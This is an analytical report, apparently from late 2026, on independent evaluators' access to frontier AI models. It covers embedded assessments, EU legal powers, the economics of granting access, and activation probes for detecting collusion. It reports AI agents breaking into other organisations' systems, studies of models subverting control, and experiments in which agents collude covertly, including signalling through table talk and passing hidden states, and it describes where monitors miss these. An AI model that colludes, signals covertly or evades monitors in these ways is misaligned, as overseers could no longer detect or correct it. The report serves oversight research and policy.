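OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules for them. Each organisation works within an agreed scope in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The rules include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict where people may work after they leave a sensitive job. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

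Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project as a study of whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The team will examine whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and to checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). Apollo also gets training data, test results, monitoring records, conversations with researchers, and tools and computing power for its own experiments.

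Activations aren't on that list. Anyone who can run a checkpoint with suitable software could compute activations from the weights it contains, but OpenAI could also limit Apollo to sending text to the checkpoints. Activations would help most with the fourth question, because a team that reads only text can't examine reasoning that a model never writes down.

METR plans two assessments. The first covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within the run. It may sample from the relevant checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records. Sampling produces text, so the access described does not include activations either. The second, which the two sides have only provisionally agreed to, would test OpenAI's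 monitors.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents and the models' raw chains of thought. They can run some of their own tools on these models. The terms don't mention activations. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Afterwards, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions, so a refused request for activations would become public.

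OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce but covers computing, equipment and workspace, and must approve each member of the team. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly. The committee also gets the full, unredacted report.

The public gets much less. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on internal models, and a main argument for embedding evaluators was that ordinary tests miss such risks. Transluce chairs the network behind the open letter, yet these terms fall short of the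 letter's condition on redactions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and hopes for a deeper assessment in early 2027.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from outside. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

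OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving evaluators access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since an evaluator can have deep access to one subject without seeing the company as an employee does.

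Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI calls such a confirmation an "attestation", meaning that the company vouches for a statement about itself. This is unrelated to enclave attestation, which a chip produces.

### Goodfire and the models' internals

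Only one of the four agreements at OpenAI, the one with Goodfire, expressly covers model internals. Goodfire sells tools for interpreting neural networks. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its own platform "to analyze model internals". This almost certainly includes reading activations, because most interpretability methods start from them. In its short description, OpenAI doesn't specify which models or layers Goodfire may examine, or whether it may also steer them.

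However, the work is meant to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will "publish learnings and findings" along the way, but it could do that by publishing a useful new technique without saying whether OpenAI's models are safe. Apollo, by contrast, has promised two public reports with methods, conclusions and limitations.

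Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. Problems that Goodfire finds during training may get fixed sooner than problems in a public report, but a contractor who helps build a model is poorly placed to audit it. If the contract is large enough to count as significant business, Goodfire would also fail the open letter's test of independence.

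The arrangement is still evidence of what a provider will tolerate. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and notes that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over the company. OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire, has therefore let a company backed by a rival study its models' internals. It must have judged that contracts, screening and a controlled workplace would protect its secrets well enough, at least from people whose work it finds useful.

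The agreements compare as follows:

| Evaluator | Main material | May it read activations? | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's risk team | Probably, if that team can | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Not among the items promised for the first stage | Redactions; employees' statements need confirmation |
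| METR at OpenAI | Samples, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not among the items promised | Redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests | Not in the published terms | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Almost certainly | Publishes findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

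The evaluator with the clearest access to activations has the weakest duty to tell the public what it learns from them. The evaluators who will report to the public have been promised mostly text, records and conversations.

### The first report, and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November, METR published the first large assessment to come out of this kind of access. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and employee surveys. But they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

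METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. AP (2026) reported the doubling the same day.

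METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

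The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts can't interpret the evidence for themselves.

However, Anthropic didn't use its powers to suppress every unwelcome finding. METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

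*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public would probably not have learned about these differences without an outsider who had read both versions.

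This was an imperfect test of the October arrangement. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the assessment, which is broader than the redactions it announced in October. The work also began two months before that announcement, so METR may have been under older terms. METR's next reports should show whether the redactions have become narrower in practice.

### How independent the evaluators are

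Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. This revocable access is the main weakness in the comparison with banks, where supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't remove them. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

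METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. Donors fund it, and it takes no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies either, though it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many evaluators share funders, board members and former employers with one another and with the industry they assess.

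Bak-Coleman's second article examines AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that METR and Transluce use to disclose their working conditions. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the company or its direct competitors. METR could answer no for the Anthropic assessment, even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them, but someone who read only that answer would miss the conflict. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Adding recent jobs and pending offers to AEF-1 would be an easy improvement.

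Evaluators would still want to be invited back if the questionnaire changed. The open letter calls for secure funding and protection against retaliation, but none of these agreements is known to guarantee continued access after a critical report.

### People and attested probes

Embedded evaluators can follow up on what they find and ask questions that nobody thought of when signing the agreement. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said of interviews with employees. An embedded evaluator might follow up on a lead from a model's activations in an afternoon, whereas Pour Demain's design would require a new agreement for each new test. A probe also could not have revealed that Anthropic's private report differed from its public one.

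An attested result is easier to check than METR's report. Readers of the report have to believe that Anthropic showed METR the right data, that METR interpreted it sensibly, and that the redacted parts support the conclusions. With a signed probe score, they have to trust the chip maker, the physical security of the machine, and whoever reviewed the code and decided what the score means. A second evaluator can also run the same code on the next model, which is easier than repeating 15 interviews. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

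Under the embedded agreements, the provider decides what to redact after reading the finished report. With an enclave, both sides set the filter's rules before anyone knows the result, so a provider that has agreed to release ten accuracy figures can't later remove the embarrassing one. The provider must still agree to such a release first, and attestation doesn't make it more willing to do so.

The companies started with human evaluators, probably because a contract needs no new software and because they can approve each person, withdraw access and read the report before publication. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the choice, since someone who works in the building for months learns far more than someone who receives only a probe's scores. Charnock and colleagues note that work on site allows stronger physical security than remote testing but exposes evaluators to more sensitive information,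 sometimes by accident. They recommend supervision, separate work areas, vetting and limits on what people may take away.

The two kinds of access would complement each other. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI had to accept code that nobody outside Google could inspect. An embedded evaluator could read such code, confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, and help choose a probe worth running. The enclave would then sign the score. Readers could check that the score came from the named model without seeing its design. The evaluator could explain what the score means.

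## Legal duties and commercial reasons to grant or refuse access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which evaluators to admit and largely set the terms. Since August 2026, European law has let a regulator demand much deeper access than either company has publicly offered. American state laws haven't let regulators demand as much. A provider that faces no legal demand has to weigh the possible gains from granting access against the possible losses, and attestation mainly reduces one of those losses.

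### What the EU code says about activations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Providers can meet those duties by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, teams that evaluate a model should have adequate access to it, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. This applies to a provider's own teams and to independent external evaluators.

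Signatories promise to have external evaluators test a model before release. They can skip external testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. They can also skip it if they searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators must agree to protect confidential information. In return, the provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. AVERI used an enclave to get similar protection for its prompts in the Gemini pilot.

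Once a model is on the market, signatories also promise free access for an adequate number of external evaluators. This access covers the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought, but activations aren't listed.

Before release, an evaluator's claim to activations depends on the words "as appropriate". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" broadly, as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". A provider may achieve that purpose through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the method that providers accept as best at the time. If no provider lets outsiders read activations, each can say that refusing is still best practice.

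"State of the art" is more demanding because it refers to the forefront of research and technology, and under the Code, appropriate measures will often have to reach it. An evaluator could cite Pour Demain's test on GLM-5.1 as evidence that attested access is now state of the art. A provider could reply that nobody has tried it on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues, in their January paper on access levels, place full access to activations under the third and most innovative standard, though they expect the standards to change. On their reading, a provider could usually comply without granting full access to activations.

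The drafters probably left the word open because methods change quickly and deeper access carries security risks, which providers are supposed to take into account under the Code. A provider still has to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, what access its evaluators had. The AI Office can ask a provider to justify relying on best practice when something better existed.

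The Code also mentions attested enclaves, but only to protect unreleased weights while a model runs, and it again adds the qualifier "as appropriate". A provider that installs enclaves for this reason has already paid for part of what an evaluator would need.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act itself gives the Commission stronger powers. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), the AI Office may evaluate a model when the provider's answers to earlier questions are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the separate Article 91 power to request information the foundation of the whole system. Providers risk a fine if they ignore either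 kind of request or give misleading information.

Article 92 doesn't mention activations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets rules for applying the article, lists the kinds of access the European Commission may request. They include the weights, the machines that host the model, everything the provider's employees can reach, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't define "system state", but activations are the most obvious part of a running model's state, so the phrase very probably covers both reading and steering them.

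The Commission can also set a minimum access speed. This could matter for activations, since capturing them slowed one model in Pour Demain's test set-up by a factor of nearly five. The provider may have to turn off any logging that would show what the Commission is testing. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so a provider could object to a request for weights when a probe's scores would be enough.

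When the Commission chooses an expert, it has to consider whether that expert has had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the evaluators who know these companies best may have the most trouble showing that they are independent.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The implementing regulation followed on 10 August. In urgent cases, it lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

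So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office had already received documents the companies volunteered and found them insufficient. If it finds their formal answers insufficient too, it will have grounds to demand access.

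On 5 December, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly in December. The Commission is not publicly known to have demanded access to a model under Article 92.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. If that exclusion covers internal models like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission couldn't use Article 92 to examine them, even if they are dangerous. Signatories of the Code have promised to manage risks during development as well, but that promise is voluntary.

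### Three American states

The American laws closest to these rules come from California, New York and Illinois. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises all three, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Their duties mostly concern publication and reporting:

| Rules | Main duties | Access to activations | Position in December 2026 |
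|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluation before release | "As appropriate" | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access on the Commission's demand | Very probably | Enforceable since August |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | No such duty | In force since January |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No such duty | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
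| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | No stated right | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

Illinois law comes closest to requiring outside access. An auditor there could ask to see activations, but may need only documents and interviews to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Huxiu notes that the law expressly covers model development, while its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

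### The provider's decision as an inequality

Suppose that no law settles the matter, and that an evaluator asks to run probes on a provider's newest model. The provider would gain from agreeing if

F + C + R > pL + K + T + D + E

The left side contains the benefits. F is the value of finding faults early, C is credibility with customers and governments, and R is the value of forestalling stricter rules. On the right, p is the probability that the evaluation leads to a leak and L is the resulting loss, so pL is the expected loss. K is the cost of staff and computing, T is the cost of a later release, D is the harm from damaging findings, and E is the cost of creating evidence that someone could use in a lawsuit.

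The following numbers, in millions of dollars, are invented:

| Term | Ordinary access | Attested access |
|---|---|---|
| F, faults found early | 6 | 6 |
| C, credibility | 5 | 5 |
| R, stricter rules forestalled | 3 | 3 |
| **Total benefits** | **14** | **14** |
| pL, expected loss from a leak | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 0.2% × 1,000 = 2 |
| K, staff and computing | 2 | 3 |
| T, later release | 3 | 3 |
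| D, damaging findings | 3 | 3 |
| E, evidence for lawsuits | 2 | 2 |
| **Total costs** | **20** | **13** |

With ordinary access, the provider would lose 6 million by agreeing. An enclave and a filter on its output reduce the probability of a leak from 1% to 0.2%. They also raise the cost of staff and computing by 1 million, because someone has to set up the enclave and the model runs more slowly inside it. With these protections, agreeing leaves the provider 1 million better off. A signed result might also be more convincing to customers, which would raise C, but the example ignores this.

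The result depends heavily on p. With attestation, the other costs come to 11 million, so the provider benefits only if the expected loss from a leak is below 3 million. For a potential loss of a billion, that means p must be below 0.3%. A security team that believed the enclave reduced p only to 0.4% would still recommend refusing. Research on what activations could leak shows that some attacks work, but it doesn't estimate the probability of a leak when a vetted evaluator works behind a filter, so two competent people could disagree about whether to grant access.

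If the provider suspects that its model would do badly, and damaging findings would therefore cost it 7 million instead of 3 million, attested access would cost 17 million in total and bring in 14 million. Even an enclave with no risk of a leak would only lower the cost to 15 million. Attestation can persuade a provider worried about theft, but not one worried about the findings. Outsiders can't easily tell which worry is behind a refusal, because either provider can cite security.

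Lawsuits are a related worry, and Bot Mutiny lists one over the Hugging Face break-in among OpenAI's troubles. A report that a probe had flagged deception before an incident could help a plaintiff argue that the company knew of the risk. Refusing to look also carries some legal risk, since the plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have checked.

### What OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests

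OpenAI's talks with the startup Goodfire are some evidence of how much a provider values finding faults. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI leaders including Sam Altman spoke several times with Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that they discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

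The timing suggests that F rises after an incident. A company that has just failed to explain its own model's behaviour has a concrete reason to look at activations. But the $5 billion price is not a measure of F, because it would also have bought Goodfire's staff, its products, and control of a company that Anthropic had backed.

Buying Goodfire would also have removed much of the right side of the inequality, because its researchers would have become OpenAI employees and OpenAI could have decided what they published. The talks therefore show that OpenAI wanted its models' activations examined, but not that it wanted outsiders to examine them and report to the public. Goodfire's current role at OpenAI also mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.

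### How large the other costs are

Charnock and colleagues' two main concerns about deeper access are security and staff time. An evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. An enclave can't erase what someone has learned, but an evaluator who receives only probe scores learns less that they could pass on.

Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an auditor does, and separate people for separate duties. They point out that a provider may lack staff with the experience to set these up, or that those staff may have no time. K may therefore be larger than an estimate based on salaries, because the security engineers who could supervise an evaluation are also needed to protect the model. They recommend a single contact person for the evaluator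 and standard terms, which would reduce the time both sides spend negotiating. They also note that enclaves have so far required all the parties to be online at the same time.

Release schedules have been tight. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A model can also change during a longer evaluation, so the evaluators may test a version that customers never use. Deeper access could save some time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see a model's output probabilities need fewer samples to get a statistically reliable result. They don't claim the same for activations, and a new probe takes time to build.

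An evaluator with more time, information and access is also less likely to report a danger that isn't there, so access doesn't always increase D. A provider confident in its model should value this.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits might outweigh the costs, partly because companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak for access to activations, because the companies chose how much access to give in those assessments and mostly gave black-box access. Their choices suggest that the benefits of black-box access exceed its costs, but provide little evidence about deeper access.

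### Why good news may stay private

An argument from economics suggests that providers with safe models should volunteer the evidence anyway. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five providers have safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the possible scores but not which provider has which score, and they pay more for a safer model.

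If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model has the average score, 6. The providers with 10 and 8 score higher, so they publish. The average of the unpublished scores falls to 4, so the provider with 6 publishes too. That leaves 4 and 2, with an average of 3, so the provider with 4 publishes as well. Customers can then work out that the last provider has a 2, so every score becomes known even though no law requires publication.

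This argument depends on providers being able to prove their results. Attestation helps because a signed probe score is hard to invent. But the argument also depends on publication having no drawbacks. If publishing lowers each provider's payoff by 2.5 points, those with 10 and 8 still publish, but the others stop. The provider with 6 would get 3.5 by publishing, but 4, the average of the silent group, by staying silent. In the real decision, K, T and the risk of a leak are such drawbacks.

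Customers must also understand the result. They can tell that a score of 10 is better than 8, but they may not know what to conclude when a deception probe flags 3% of conversations. The model might be deceiving people, or the probe might be reacting to stories about lying. The provider may also have chosen the layer and threshold that made its model look best. Experts struggle with interpretation too, as METR did with much of Anthropic's internal evidence.

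Such tests have no common standard, so customers don't expect any particular result and don't become suspicious when it is missing. A provider can also avoid having bad results to report by never running the test. And because some secrets do need protection, a safe provider with a valuable architecture might stay silent as easily as a careless one.

Finally, much of the benefit of granting access goes to other companies. If an evaluator finds a new kind of failure in one provider's model and publishes the method, rivals can check their own models for free. If the discovery prevents a disaster, the whole industry avoids the public anger and new laws that would have followed. A provider would pay all the costs of granting access but get only part of the benefit, so it may refuse even when the total benefit would exceed the costs.

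Transluce plans to publish any requests that OpenAI refuses. This addresses one of these problems, because readers learn more from a specific refusal than from ordinary silence.

### Mandates

A legal duty can give a provider reason to grant access even when it expects bad results. In the example with damaging findings, attested access would leave the provider $3 million worse off. If its turnover were $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. Refusal would then cost more than access if the chance of paying that fine were above 1%.

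That chance depends on enforcement. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A small team that learns of incidents this way will have trouble deciding which activations to request, let alone interpreting them.

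A regulator that receives weights also becomes a target for thieves. A provider has a good reason to offer attested access voluntarily, because the Commission may otherwise ask for the weights themselves. The provider could propose an enclave that returns the agreed results and argue that this is enough. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access, which could include an enclave. In this situation, R could be much larger than in the example.

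A mandate could also require the wrong thing. In AuditBench, better ways of questioning a model usually exposed more hidden behaviour than tools that used activations. If the law required every provider to submit a set of probe scores, providers might produce them as a formality. A better rule would require providers to grant read access when an evaluator can explain what it would add, and to give a written reason for any refusal. The AI Office could do much of this without a new law by clarifying what it regards as "appropriate".

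### Customers and insurers

Large customers could ask for evidence in their contracts. A government department might buy a model only if an independent evaluator had run agreed probes on it and each answer came with proof that the same model had produced it. This would increase C, because credibility would then win sales. But only a few companies offer the strongest models, so one buyer has limited bargaining power. If every department invented its own tests, providers would also face many small evaluations instead of one good one. Several governments could agree on a common test, ideally starting with proof of which model they are using, since that is easier to define than honesty.

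Insurers could offer lower premiums to providers that grant access. If an insurer expected attested probes to reduce a provider's claims from $20 million a year to $15 million, it could cut the annual premium by up to $5 million and be no worse off. A $5 million discount would cover the whole shortfall in the example with damaging findings. But insurers set prices from past claims, and little history shows whether a good probe score predicts fewer incidents. Insurers also care only about losses their policies cover, and the worst disasters would exceed what any insurer could pay.

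### Agreements between rivals

If all the leading providers granted the same access at the same stage, none would lose customers by releasing later than its rivals. T would fall for each of them, and no company would bear the burden alone for benefits that all share. Dario Amodei's call for every leading company to admit evaluators follows this reasoning. But someone would have to check that every provider kept the agreement, and rivals that coordinate their release schedules may violate competition law.

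Rivals could also test each other. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to such an arrangement even before the summer's security incidents. A competitor has the expertise and a strong motive to find faults. It would also gain the most from a provider's secrets, so a provider would find it harder to let a rival read activations than to let anyone else do so. An enclave with a strict filter would be especially useful here, provided that neither company ran the machines alone. Customers would still have to wonder whether a rival's criticism was fair, or whether the two had agreed to go easy on each other.

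### Protection for evaluators

Evaluators may soften their findings if the provider can sue them or withdraw their access. The Code's signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators of models already on the market who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential data. The provider normally may not delay publication for more than 30 working days after it learns of a finding. These protections are much firmer than the redaction terms Transluce accepted at OpenAI. However, the Code doesn't expressly extend the promise to evaluations before release, when access to activations would be most useful.

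Gao reports that the AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. Embedded evaluators might be able to use it, although their confidentiality agreements could make them hesitate.

Providers object that an evaluator who can't be silenced is more likely to publish damaging findings and leave evidence for a lawsuit, so stronger protection raises D and E. If access stays voluntary, some providers will therefore admit fewer evaluators or show them less. Protection works best together with a duty to grant access, so that a provider can't avoid a critical evaluator by admitting nobody.

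## What a deployment shared by several providers would need

An evaluator needs one provider's consent to probe one model, but may need consent from several competing providers to probe a system that a company has built from their models. An evaluator looking for collusion, for example, may need access to more than one of the models, because each agent's messages can look harmless until someone compares them.

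In a hypothetical case, a hospital network buys surgical gloves through an automated negotiation with three suppliers. Each supplier takes part through an agent, a language model that acts for it. Supplier A's agent runs on a closed model from provider A, supplier B's on a closed model from provider B, and supplier C's on an open model that the hospital network hosts. The agents discuss quantities and delivery in a shared channel and revise their bids over several rounds, and the hospital network's staff choose the winner. As the deployer, the hospital network worries that two agents might agree to keep prices high, so it hires an independent monitor to look for collusion.

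### What probes on several agents have detected

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, set up groups of four agents and secretly told two of them to steer the group towards a particular decision. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the colluders' activations from the honest agents'. They trained it on 36 committee discussions in which the colluders had actually coordinated, on subjects from liver transplants to food safety.

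The probe scores each agent, but the monitor has to classify the group as a whole. Rose and colleagues tried five methods. The simplest takes the highest score, which suits a group with one conspicuous colluder. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0 give 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. This suits a group in which two agents score well above the rest. A third measures how similar the agents' activation vectors are, without using the scores.

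They then applied the probes, without retraining, to new tasks such as sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through casual table talk. The results below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

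| Model | Committees | New tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Each value is for the best of the five methods, and no method was best everywhere. Anyone running a real monitor would have to choose one method beforehand, so they should expect somewhat worse results. In another test, with two colluders among eight agents, the highest-score method fell to 0.51 on the new tasks.

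Claude Sonnet 5, reading the blackjack transcripts, did worse than the probes when its only examples were the committee discussions, catching 11 of 20 collusive games. With examples of card counting, it caught all 20 with no false alarms. Activations therefore helped most when the monitor had no examples of the kind of scheme it had to detect.

A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss most collusive runs when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of the collusive runs on the new tasks. Suppose the hospital held 10,000 negotiations a year and 20 were collusive. The monitor would catch about 8 and raise about 100 false alarms.

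It is also unclear what the probes detect. In the tests above, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The probe designed by Rose and colleagues couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text, because it had mostly been detecting the instruction. In the purchasing case, such a probe could flag an agent as a colluder even though it had ignored an improper order from its supplier.

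Mohsin and Rahman found signs of the decision to collude itself. They gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices. With the instruction removed, the probe scored 0.73. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts, while the best monitor that used only the agents' public positions caught 5%. When the researchers trained the goal of colluding into the agents' weights instead of stating it in a prompt, the probes scored 0.995.

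Collusion that nobody asked for is harder to detect. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that had to approve each other's work, although a software fault kept the agents from checking it properly. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but the agents wrote about colluding in only two. The best of the five detection methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than chance. Some of the agents counted as colluding may simply have judged the work badly.

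*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the purchasing case. Agents bid in auctions, and a cartel keeps bids low by passing hidden states directly from one model to another. Most of the monitor needs no examples of collusion because it learns what ordinary exchanges look like. It scored 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. But the researchers told the receiving agent to expect a private signal, and models from rival providers can normally exchange only text. None of these experiments included a closed model, so the hospital's monitor would need a trial on the hospital's own mix of models before anyone relied on its alarms.

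### A separate probe for each model

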